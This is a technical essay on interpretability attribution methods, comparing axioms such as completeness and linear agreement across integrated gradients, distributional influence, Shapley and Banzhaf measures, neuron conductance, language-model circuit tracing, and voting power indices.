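$$P = \int w(a)\, P_a\, da \;\Rightarrow\; \chi_i(f, P) = \int w(a)\, \chi_i(f, P_a)\, da.$$

For example, if a quarter of the images show cats and the rest show dogs, the influence over all the images is a quarter of the influence over the cat images plus three quarters of the influence over the dog images.

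The average gradient is the only measure that satisfies all three axioms. To prove this, start with a distribution $P_a$ that puts all its weight on one input $a$, and let $c$ be the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ at $a$. Compare $f$ with the linear function $\ell(x) = c\,x_i$. By linear agreement, the influence of feature $i$ on $\ell$ is $c$. The two functions have the same partial derivative at $a$, the only input that $P_a$ can produce, so by distributional marginality the influence on $f$ is also $c$. Any other distribution $P$ is a mixture of such one-input distributions with weights $P(a)$. Distribution linearity therefore gives

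$$\chi_i(f, P) = \int P(a)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(a)\, da,$$

which is the average gradient.

The proof needs all three axioms. The average of the squared derivative satisfies every axiom except linear agreement, and the median derivative satisfies every axiom except distribution linearity. A measure that shifts all the inputs by a fixed amount and then averages the gradient violates only distributional marginality.

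### Linear agreement against completeness

Completeness does not follow from these axioms, and no measure can satisfy both completeness and linear agreement for all inputs and baselines. For the one-feature model $f(x) = 3x$, linear agreement requires an influence of 3 for every input and baseline. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, which is 3 if the feature goes from 0 to 1 but 6 if it goes from 0 to 2.

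One might think that this is only a matter of units, since a coefficient is a rate and an output change is an amount. Suppose linear agreement is replaced by a rule for amounts, under which a linear feature scores $\alpha_i (x_i - x_i')$. The same proof then singles out

$$(x_i - x_i') \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z)\, P(z)\, dz.$$

These scores are in the units of the output, but they don't necessarily sum to the output change. With all of $P$ on the input, for example, they sum to 3 for three-input AND, as before. If $P$ is uniform on the line from baseline to input, the formula becomes integrated gradients and the scores sum to the output change. Completeness therefore depends on $P$ as well as on the units, and Leino and colleagues want to let the user choose $P$.

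### Inputs that occur

Their reason is what they call distributional faithfulness, which requires the scores to depend on the model's behaviour on inputs from the distribution the user cares about. Training does little to make a deep network behave sensibly on other inputs, and a straight line from a black image to a photograph passes through dimmed photographs that may never occur in the data. Leino and colleagues point out that the axioms for integrated gradients do not prevent such inputs from affecting the scores.

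A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model has two features whose mean $m = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ is always below 0.4 or above 0.6 in real data. Compare these two models:

$$f_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_B = x_1 + x_2 + h(m)\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

Here $h$ is a smooth function that is zero except between 0.4 and 0.6, where the area under its curve is 5. The two models give the same output on every input that occurs. With the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives $(1, 1)$ for $f_A$ but $(6, -4)$ for $f_B$, because the line from the baseline to the input crosses the region where the models differ. Both lists sum to the output change of 2, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. If $P$ covers only real data, the distributional influence is $(1,1)$ for both models.

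Distributional marginality excludes the model's behaviour far from the data, but not its behaviour just outside them, because a partial derivative at a real input also depends on the model's output at neighbouring inputs, which may not be real. Suppose two features always have equal values in the data. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then give the same output for every real input, yet their influences are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The influences differ because each partial derivative depends on changing one feature without the other, and even a slight change of this kind produces an input that never occurs.

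A user who is free to choose $P$ can also choose it badly. If $P$ covers only an input where the function is saturated, the influence is 0, as with the plain gradient. Spreading $P$ evenly from the baseline to the input avoids this in the earlier one-feature example. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that their measure satisfies the sensitivity axiom only if the user builds the baseline into $P$ in a similar way.

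### Counting changed classifications

Influence measures without completeness were not new in 2018. Three years earlier, Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, had derived one for classifiers whose inner workings are unknown. It starts from a dataset $B$ of profiles, each a list of feature values such as a user's gender, age and language. Every profile $a$ has a label $v(a)$ of 0 or 1. The influence of feature $i$ is

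$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B}\; \sum_{b} \bigl|v(a_{-i}, b) - v(a)\bigr|,$$

where $(a_{-i}, b)$ is the profile $a$ with feature $i$ set to $b$, and the inner sum covers the values $b$ for which this profile is also in the dataset. The formula counts how often changing that feature alone changes the label.

They had first considered additivity, an axiom in the classical derivations of both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. It requires a feature's influence on the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its influences on each. Their symmetry axiom requires influence to stay the same when someone relabels the features or swaps the values of a feature, such as "male" and "female". Together with the dummy axiom, additivity and symmetry force every influence to be zero.

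The proof starts with a classifier that gives the label 1 to a single profile. By symmetry, feature $i$ has the same influence whichever of its values that profile contains. Adding up one such classifier for each value of feature $i$, with the other features fixed, gives a classifier that ignores feature $i$. By the dummy axiom, the influences therefore sum to zero, and since they are all equal, each is zero. Every other classifier is a sum of one-profile classifiers, so by additivity its influences are all zero too.

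Datta and colleagues therefore replaced additivity with the disjoint union axiom. For any split of the profiles labelled 0 into two groups, a feature's influence on the whole dataset must equal the sum of its influences when each group is compared with the profiles labelled 1. The same must hold for splits of the profiles labelled 1. Together with the symmetry and dummy axioms, this axiom determines the measure up to a constant factor.

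With all eight combinations of zeros and ones as the dataset, each feature's count is 2 for AND and 4 for majority. Dividing by eight gives the Banzhaf values, 1/4 and 1/2. A feature can change the output of AND only when the other two are both on, and it can change the output of majority only when the other two disagree, which happens twice as often. The scores sum to 3/4 for AND and 3/2 for majority. Efficiency isn't one of the axioms, and no single constant factor could bring both sums to 1.

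The measure was still useful without a fixed total. In a test on Google's display advertising, the researchers simulated 1,200 users with different settings for gender, age and language, and applied a version of the measure for ad frequencies to 55 common ads. Comparing scores across ads was enough to pick out one on which language had an influence of 0.167, the highest of any feature on any ad. The average influence of language was 0.033. The ad was in Spanish, and Google had shown it only to the simulated users whose language was set to Spanish.

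### A measure that keeps efficiency

In 2016, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, proposed a measure that does satisfy efficiency, the game-theoretic counterpart of completeness. Datta and Sen later questioned completeness for influence measures in the 2018 paper they wrote with Leino and others.

Quantitative Input Influence measures how much a quantity changes when an analyst replaces a feature's value with one drawn at random from that feature's distribution in the population. For example, a moving company's classifier might approve 20% of the women who apply. If randomising their gender leaves this rate unchanged but randomising their lifting ability raises it considerably, the classifier is using lifting ability rather than gender, even though the two are correlated.

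Changing one feature at a time often has no effect. Suppose a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich. A young, poor person would still be rejected if only their age or only their income changed. In census records used to predict income, Datta and colleagues found that no single feature had any influence for more than half of 19,537 people. They therefore randomise sets of features, treat the effect of each set as its worth in a cooperative game, and use the Shapley value to average each feature's marginal contributions.

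They justify the Shapley value by a theorem of Young's, which shows that it is the only value to satisfy symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. Monotonicity requires a feature's score to rise if its marginal contributions rise. Efficiency here fixes the sum of the scores at

$$\Pr\bigl(c(X) \neq c(x)\bigr),$$

the probability that a randomly chosen person $X$ receives a different classification $c$ from the person $x$ under study. Datta and colleagues find this total natural, because random changes are unlikely to affect the outcome if nearly everyone receives the same classification.

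Because this total differs from the output change used by integrated gradients, Quantitative Input Influence can distinguish AND from majority. Suppose each feature is on or off with equal probability, independently of the others, and the input to explain is $(1,1,1)$. A random input gets a different output with probability 7/8 for AND and 1/2 for majority. By symmetry, each feature scores a third of that probability, which is 7/24 for AND and 1/6 for majority. Complete methods that use a single baseline and treat features symmetrically give 1/3 in both cases, as the previous section showed. Quantitative Input Influence also divides its total equally here, but the total depends on how likely a random input is to change the output.

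Datta and colleagues do not claim that efficiency is required. Their appendix cites a theorem by Marcin Malawski, in which replacing efficiency with a rule about merging players, and adding the dummy axiom, leads to the Banzhaf value. They call the choice between averages such as the Shapley and Banzhaf values normative. The Banzhaf value mostly measures contributions to sets of about half the features, while the Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight. Datta and colleagues consider it reasonable to average over small sets alone if an analyst can change only a few features at once, although the resulting scores generally violate efficiency.

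### Influence from data alone

Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, objected to the random replacements because drawing features independently can produce impossible inputs, such as the record of a pregnant man, and because the analyst must be able to run the classifier on those inputs. Their own measures use only a dataset of points labeled 1 or −1 and require no access to the classifier.

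Their axioms include monotonicity in a different sense from Young's. If someone argues that a bank rejected an applicant because of her age, finding an older applicant whom the bank also rejected should strengthen the argument, and finding an older applicant whom it accepted should weaken it. The non-bias axiom requires every feature's expected influence to be zero when the other points' labels are random. The remaining four axioms are technical and require the scores to vary continuously with the data, to stay the same if all the labels flip or all the points shift together, and to rotate with the data.

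The measures that satisfy these axioms are exactly those of the form

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} (y - x)\, \alpha(\lVert y - x\rVert)\, s(x, y),$$

where $s(x, y)$ is 1 if the points $x$ and $y$ have the same label and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is any non-negative function of the distance between them. Each point with the same label pulls the list of scores towards itself, and each point with the other label pushes it away.

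The rotation axiom is incompatible with completeness. If the sign of every feature in the dataset is reversed, the axiom requires every score to change sign, so their sum does too. The labels stay the same, so a total that depends only on labels would have to equal its own negative, and so be zero.

Sliwinski and colleagues tested the measure on 12,156 small photographs of happy and sad faces, treating each pixel as a feature. For one happy face, the scores pointed to a bright mouth with dark corners, and shifting each pixel in the direction of its score seemed to widen the smile. For a tilted face, which had few similar examples in the data, the scores had no clear meaning. The 2015 counting measure would have given every pixel a score of zero, because no two photographs differed in only one pixel.

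Rejecting completeness leaves open which axioms an influence measure should satisfy. In 2010, David Baehrens and colleagues proposed estimating the probability of a label from nearby data and taking its derivative. This derivative is similar to the gradient of a network. Sliwinski and colleagues show that it violates monotonicity and non-bias. Adding points with the same label just beyond the point of interest can flatten the estimated probability there, which lowers the derivative even though the new points are evidence of the feature's influence.

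### Merging features

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) replaces efficiency with axioms about groups of features. The resulting measure, the Banzhaf interaction index, scores every set of features. A single feature's score is its Banzhaf value, and a pair's score is the average effect of adding both features minus the sum of their separate effects. In a film review, for example, "not" and "bad" can each have a negative score while the pair "not bad" has a positive one.

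Their main departure from the Shapley value is generalised 2-efficiency, which requires that when two features are merged, the merged feature's score equals the sum of their separate scores. For example, one text-processing program might treat "isn't" as a single word, and another might split it into "is" and "n't". Under this axiom, the score of "isn't" in the first program equals the sum of the scores of "is" and "n't" in the second.

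A measure that treats interchangeable features alike cannot satisfy both this rule and efficiency, as three-input AND shows. Under efficiency, each of the three features must score 1/3. After features 2 and 3 merge, the two remaining features are interchangeable, so each must score 1/2, but the rule requires the merged feature to score 2/3, the sum of its parts' scores. Under the Banzhaf value, each feature scores 1/4 before the merger, and the merged feature scores 1/2, as the rule requires. The total rises from 3/4 to 1 because feature 1's score rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

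Patel and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on census data, where two features recorded the same level of education in different forms. For one person, a Shapley-based index gave these features interactions with marital status of −0.068 and 0.050, which sum to −0.018. When the two features were merged into one, the index gave −0.077. With the Banzhaf interaction index, the merged value matched the sum.

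Patel and colleagues combine generalised 2-efficiency with symmetry, monotonicity and a limit condition, which requires the score of the full set of features to equal that set's dividend. The dividend is 1 for AND and −2 for majority, although the output changes by 1 in both cases. The limit condition is the same as completeness when there is only one feature, but with more features it does not directly constrain the sum of the single-feature scores. They compare the condition to a rate of change and therefore consider their measure closer to gradient methods.

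### What gives an influence score its scale

A defender of completeness can fairly object that some of these measures have no scale because they don't fix the total of the scores. If all the scores could double without violating any axiom, a score of 0.2 would have no definite meaning. The axioms for the 2015 counting measure leave a constant factor free, and those of Sliwinski and colleagues leave a function $\alpha$ free, although in each case the researchers suggest how to choose it.

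| Measure | Sum of feature scores | What the axioms use to fix the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional influence | Not fixed | Coefficients of linear models |
| Counting measure of 2015 | Not fixed | Nothing, since a constant is free |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Probability of a different classification | That probability |
| Monotone influence measures | Not fixed | Nothing, since $\alpha$ is free |
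| Banzhaf interaction index | Not fixed | The score of the full set |

The objection fails against distributional influence because the linear agreement axiom fixes the scale of the scores. If the scores were doubled, a feature with a coefficient of 3 in a linear model would have an influence of 6, which violates the axiom. An influence of 3 on a nonlinear model therefore means that, on average over $P$, the output responds to small changes in the feature at the same rate as a linear model with a coefficient of 3.

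A developer can test an influence value without knowing any total. Suppose the computed influence of income on a credit score is 0.02 points per dollar over a population of applicants. Raising everyone's recorded income by 10 dollars should then raise the average score by about 0.2 points. If it doesn't, either the computation is wrong or 10 dollars is too large a change for the derivative to describe.

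To compare influences with different units, a user can multiply each by a typical change in its feature. In the earlier investment model, typical changes of 1,000 dollars and 20 dollars give effects of 1,050 and 200 dollars.

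## The dispute over hidden neurons: conductance against internal influence

To learn how a network arrives at its output, researchers also score its hidden neurons, which compute intermediate values between the input and the output. The 2018 dispute over completeness began with these scores. A few months after Leino and colleagues proposed internal influence, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed conductance, an alternative that satisfies completeness, in *How Important Is a Neuron?* They also argued that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Yan had helped introduce integrated gradients the year before, and conductance extends that method to hidden neurons.

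### Two scores for a neuron

Take a layer of hidden neurons with values, or activations, $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and suppose that the output depends on the input only through this layer. The first part of the network, $h$, computes the activations from the input, and the second part, $g$, computes the output from the activations, so $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The internal influence of neuron $j$ is

$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\, P(x)\, dx,$$

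the average rate at which the output changes with the neuron's activation.

Leino and colleagues extend their measure from features to neurons by adding two axioms, neither of which requires influences to add up to a given total. Slice invariance requires a neuron's influence to depend only on how the neuron responds to the input and how the output responds to the neuron, regardless of where a researcher divides the rest of the network. The preprocessing axiom applies when a feature can be predicted perfectly from the other features. If a network computes that feature in a hidden neuron instead of receiving it as an input, the neuron must have the same influence that the feature would have had.

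Dhamdhere and colleagues start from the integrated-gradients score of each feature and ask how much of it flows through each neuron. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i},$$

so every neuron has its own term in the derivative. The conductance of neuron $j$ keeps that term alone and adds it up over the features:

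$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The integral runs along the straight line from baseline to input, as before. Summing the conductances of all the neurons in the layer recovers the full derivative inside the integral, so the total equals the sum of the integrated gradients, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. If some connections bypass the layer, part of the output change flows through them, and the layer's neurons need not account for all of it.

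The two scores differ for a network that computes three-input majority with two hidden neurons, $y_1 = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$ and $y_2 = x_1x_2x_3$, and outputs $y_1 - 2y_2$. Between the baseline $(0,0,0)$ and the input $(1,1,1)$, the first neuron rises from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. Their conductances are 3 and −2, which sum to the output change of 1. Their internal influences are their coefficients in the output, 1 and −2, for any distribution $P$, and these sum to −1.

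### The wrong sign

Dhamdhere and colleagues base their objection on an even smaller network, in which a single hidden neuron computes $y = -x$ and the output is $y$. The output falls from 0 to −1 as the input goes from the baseline 0 to 1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1 for every input and every path. They call this disagreement in sign "highly undesirable", since no other neuron in the layer could have lowered the output.

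Leino and colleagues replied that this argument takes completeness for granted, which they found "difficult to get behind". They objected to requiring completeness of sensitivity measures and cited the power index that does not satisfy it. They added that Philip Straffin had shown that the right index depends on how statistically independent the inputs are.

An influence of +1 is correct as a measure of sensitivity, because raising $y$ by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.1. The output fell because $y$ fell by 1, and multiplying the influence by this change gives −1, the same as the conductance. The influence measure also gives −1 for the input feature $x$, which reflects that raising $x$ lowers the output. The scores look contradictory only if one reads the influence of $y$ as the amount that $y$ contributed.

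The appeal to power indices is weaker, because the precedent applies to neurons only if the reasons for accepting an incomplete index apply to them too.

### The scale of a hidden neuron

A better objection, which the same example also illustrates, is that internal influence depends on the scale of a hidden neuron. A feature such as income has units that mean something to the user, but a neuron's scale depends on how the network happens to represent its calculations. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term and halve its outgoing weights, the network gives the same output for every input, but the neuron's internal influence halves. In the small network above, even the sign is arbitrary, because a neuron that computes $y = x$, followed by an output of $-y$, gives the same function but an influence of −1.

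Ranking neurons by raw influence can therefore give different orders for networks that behave identically. Conductance avoids this problem because the change in the neuron's activation offsets the change in the derivative. Slice invariance does not prevent the inconsistent rankings, since it covers only neurons that compute exactly the same function, and a rescaled neuron computes a different one.

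Fixing the scale does not require completeness, however. Multiplying the influence by the neuron's total change in activation is enough. Let $y = x^2$, let the output be $y^2$, and let the input go from 0 to 1, so that the output also changes by 1. At the fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the derivative of the output with respect to $y$ is $2\alpha^2$. Its average is

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3},$$

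and since $y$ changes by 1, the product is also 2/3. It has the units of the output, the right sign and the same value if someone rescales the neuron, but it is not complete. The conductance is

$$\int_0^1 2\alpha^2 \cdot 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.$$

It is larger because $y$ changes fastest near the end of the line, where the output is most sensitive to $y$. The objection about scale gives no reason to prefer 1 to 2/3.

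### Removing filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the scores in an experiment on an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored filters, groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the network's raw score for its top label fell. They measured the correlation between conductance and these drops.

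They did the same for internal influence, averaged along the line from baseline to image, and for two common alternatives: the activation and the gradient times the activation. They also tested all four scores on 100 inputs to a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

| Score | Complete? | Correlation with removal, images | Correlation with removal, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | Yes | 0.79 | 0.88 |
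| Internal influence | No | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Gradient × activation | No | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Activation | No | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to two scaling factors that conductance includes and internal influence leaves out, one of which was mostly negative in the review network. They conclude that the results highlight the importance of both the scaling factors and completeness. But the measure that did best in both tests, gradient times activation, is scaled to the units of the output and isn't complete.

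They call its high correlation an artefact, because switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient over a finite step. This explanation is fair, but it also undermines the test as evidence for completeness. The effects of removing neurons one at a time need not add up to the output change, as in the three-input AND example for features, and when they don't, a complete score cannot match them all.

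The test is also poorly suited to internal influence, which is a rate rather than an amount. A fairer test would raise each filter's activation slightly and record the change in output.

Gradient times activation does have faults that this test misses. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of an output $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1)$ with $y = x$ and the baseline 0. They put the input just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the problem doesn't occur, but it does occur just above 1. If the input is 1.1, the output rises by only 0.1 from the baseline. Conductance gives 0.1, while gradient times activation gives 1.1.

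In another test, they switched off filters in order of conductance until the network changed its label. This took 3.7 filters on average, out of more than 5,000. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. That is a large practical advantage for conductance, but the arbitrary scale of the neurons could explain it. They did not report the same count for gradient times activation, which would have helped to separate the effect of scale from that of completeness.

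### Selecting neurons for a class

A score that picks out important filters should also find the ones that distinguish one kind of object from another. Dhamdhere and colleagues used four sets of five labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two sets chosen at random. For each label, they used about 30 images to score the filters and 20 to test them. They trained a linear classifier on only the highest-scoring filters. The table gives the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, where guessing would give 20%.

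| Filters kept | Activation | Internal influence | Gradient × activation | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 48.5% | 62.2% | 76.0% | 81.6% |
| 15 | 55.8% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| 20 | 60.5% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

Here conductance beats gradient times activation by 12 points with five filters and by 3 with twenty. This is the best evidence in the paper that conductance offers more than the right scale. But it doesn't isolate the effect of completeness, because conductance also averages the gradient over the whole line and so avoids saturation. Isolating that effect would require a comparison, not included in the paper, between conductance and the averaged gradient times the total change in activation, which gave 2/3 in the earlier example. That score has the same scale and averaging as conductance and lacks only completeness.

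Leino and colleagues ran their own experiments on VGG16, another ImageNet network. They set neurons in its first fully connected layer to zero, in decreasing order of influence, and plotted the fall in the output. For comparison, they removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients. On average over five random classes, the output fell faster when they removed neurons than when they removed pixels. Ranking the neurons by their average influence over a class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each image. For pixels, the class-average ranking was clearly worse than the separate rankings.

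These curves support the claim that hidden neurons represent something common to a class. They provide little evidence about completeness, because the two methods differ in what they remove as well as in how they score it.

In the second experiment, the researchers built "experts", reduced networks that recognise a single class. They kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence on that class and set the rest of the layer's 4,096 neurons to zero. They tried many combinations to choose how many of each to keep. For comparison, they built experts from the neurons with the highest average activation. The table gives recall, the share of a class's images that a network identifies correctly. Precision was 1.0 throughout.

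| Class | Full network | Chosen by influence | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The best experts used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% were enough to match the full network. An incomplete score can therefore select neurons well. But activation is incomplete too, so this comparison doesn't test the axiom either. Neither side ran an experiment in which completeness was the only difference between two scores.

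### Conductance as a path method

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler formula for conductance. Move the sum over features inside the integral. By the chain rule, the factors $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ add up to $dy_j/d\alpha$, the speed at which the neuron's activation changes along the line, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\, \frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

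This is a path method with the hidden neurons in place of the features. While the input moves in a straight line, the activations trace a curve from their baseline values to their final ones. The calculation follows this curve in small steps, multiplying each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation at every step. This takes much less computation than the original calculation, which scaled so poorly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their removal test to 100 images.

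The equivalence also shows that completeness does not single out conductance, since every path method is complete. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the curve need not be monotone, because a neuron's activation can rise and then fall.

This can produce odd scores. Let $y_1 = 4x(1-x)$ and $y_2 = x$, let the output be $y_1 y_2$, and let $x$ go from 0 to 1. The output is 0 at both ends, and so is $y_1$. Yet the conductance of $y_1$ is

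$$\int_0^1 \alpha \cdot 4(1 - 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = -\frac{2}{3},$$

and that of $y_2$ is 2/3. The scores sum correctly to 0, but a neuron with the same activation at the baseline and the input receives a large negative score. Resetting it to its baseline value would change nothing.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a test on a handwritten-digit recognition network that comes closer to isolating completeness. In each of two layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values for a black image, and reset them together to those values. They compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. If every neuron in a layer is reset, complete scores must add up to exactly the change in output. The test measures how closely they match the change when only some of the neurons are reset.

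In the first layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance, which is complete, and 457.3 for the gradient times the change in activation, which is not. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. DeepLIFT with its default settings, which is also complete, had errors of 422.2 in the first layer and 145.7 in the second. The two complete methods therefore differed from each other far more than conductance differed from the incomplete method. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the near tie between conductance and the incomplete method, because saturation can distort the gradient at a single point in other networks.

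### Ranking the parts of a language model

Much recent work scores hidden units in order to find circuits, small parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. The standard experiment is patching. A researcher runs the model on one sentence, replaces a component's activation with its value from a contrasting sentence, and records the change in output. Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers estimate the effects with gradients. *Edge attribution patching* does this for the connections, or edges, between components. For a single component $c$, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula

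$$\hat e_c = \bigl(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\bigr)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation, $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences, and $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer.

This method multiplies the gradient by a change in activation to estimate the effect of patching one component while the others stay as they are. Such effects need not sum to the change in output, so even perfect estimates need not satisfy completeness. The method doesn't require the estimates to sum to that change, and it doesn't report the difference.

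A popular variant, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients by replacing the single gradient with an average along the line between the two inputs, so that it does not miss saturated components. However, it does not satisfy completeness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain that EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. In the earlier example with $y = x^2$, EAP-IG gives 2/3 and conductance gives 1. They call the EAP-IG integral "misspecified" and conductance arguably the most principled choice, but note that recent benchmarks do not use conductance.

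Another variant moves the neuron's own activation from its contrasting value to its actual one. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the rest of the input stays fixed. The exact integral therefore equals the effect of resetting that one neuron, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is Occlusion-1 applied to neurons, so it is not complete.

For finding circuits, it may not matter that the scores don't sum to the output change. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the edge scores as a ranking and scores each component by summing the absolute values of its edge scores. Even if the original scores summed to the output change, taking absolute values would break that equality.

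Requiring scores to add up to a fixed total can even make them harder to rank. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes one called information flow routes, which scales the scores of the edges into each component so that they sum to 1. A score of 0.5 then means half of what that component receives, so scores for edges into different components are not comparable. For other methods, the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring edges, but for this one it has to search for a circuit step by step.

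### Circuits whose contributions add up

Arora and colleagues themselves use RelP, a method that does keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values for the current input and multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the simplified model. Where the model multiplies two values $u$ and $v$, this calculation alone would give each the full product $uv$, for the same reason that gradient times input sums to 3 for three-input AND. RelP halves the gradient at such points to conserve the total.

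The total is useful when they trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They keep the neurons whose scores are at least 0.5% of the combined output scores of the five most likely next words. Completeness makes it meaningful to read the scores as shares of the output, which is how this threshold treats them.

On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients in almost every setting. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. This is weak evidence for completeness, because the methods differ in other ways. Also, in the tests with pairs of sentences, RelP multiplies the gradient by the change in activation between the two sentences, but takes the values of the fixed parts from only one sentence, so the scores no longer have to sum to the change in output.

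Attribution graphs are built to satisfy completeness. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). To build a graph, they train a substitute for some of the model's layers, made of "features" that are easier to interpret than neurons and of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and the factors that normalise activations.

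The direct effects between features are then linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight, and the target's value before its activation function is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is a derivative, so it measures the source's influence on the target. In this linear setting, multiplying the weight by the source's activation gives the edge, which is the source's contribution, and the contributions add up.

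The substitute does not reproduce the original layers exactly, so Ameisen and colleagues add the difference to the graph as error nodes, which contribute to other nodes but have no incoming edges. Error nodes show how much the features fail to account for, but not where it came from. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also computes the effects of error nodes, along with those of features and input words.

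The error nodes can be a substantial part of the graph. In one example, the "completeness score" was 0.80, meaning that features and input words supplied about 80% of the inputs to the nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance. A stricter score, which counts only paths from the input words to the output that avoid error nodes, was 0.61. Both scores use the absolute values of the edges, so this completeness differs from the axiom. Arora and colleagues use the word differently again, to mean how much of a behaviour survives when they remove the circuit, which is ideally 0.

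Researchers also cut the graphs down to a readable size and count whatever they remove as error. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes kept, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

Contributions can add up exactly and still leave out the important step. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally", but it cannot show why the model attended to that word, because the method holds attention fixed. When the model refused a scrambled-spelling request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

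To test whether the graphs predict how the model responds to changes, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features and measured the effects on others. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the simplified model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sums in the graph are exact for the original prompt, where the researchers fixed the attention patterns and added the error nodes. They may no longer be exact once an activation changes.

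## Power indices that sum to one and power indices that do not

Leino and colleagues' appeal to voting power depends on why researchers accept a power index whose values have no fixed total, and on whether those reasons apply to features as well as voters.

### Counting swings

A voting game is a cooperative game in which every coalition is worth either 1 or 0. A coalition worth 1 wins, meaning a motion passes if its members vote yes and everyone else votes no. Extra yes votes never turn a win into a loss. If "on" means a yes vote, three-input AND is the unanimity rule for a committee of three, and three-input majority is ordinary majority rule.

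A voter has a swing when, given the other votes, their vote decides the outcome. In a voting game, a voter's marginal contribution is 1 if they have a swing and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf value is therefore the probability of having a swing when the others vote independently and at random. With three voters, it is 1/4 under unanimity, where a swing requires the other two to vote yes, and 1/2 under majority rule, where a swing requires them to disagree.

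A member's Shapley–Shubik index is instead the share of orders in which that member is the pivot. The members join the yes side one at a time, and the pivot is the one who turns it from a losing coalition into a winning one. Under unanimity the pivot is always the third to join, and under majority rule always the second. Each member comes third in two of the six possible orders and second in two, so the index is 1/3 under both rules.

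The pivot probabilities must add up to 1 because every order has exactly one pivot. The number of swings is not fixed in this way, because several voters can have a swing at once, or none can. Under majority rule, nobody has a swing if all three members vote the same way, but if they split two to one, both members of the larger side do. Six of the eight possible divisions of the votes are two to one, so there are 12 swings in total, an average of 3/2 per division. Under unanimity, all three members have a swing when everyone votes yes, and a lone opponent has one in each of three other divisions. That makes six swings in total, an average of 3/4 per division.

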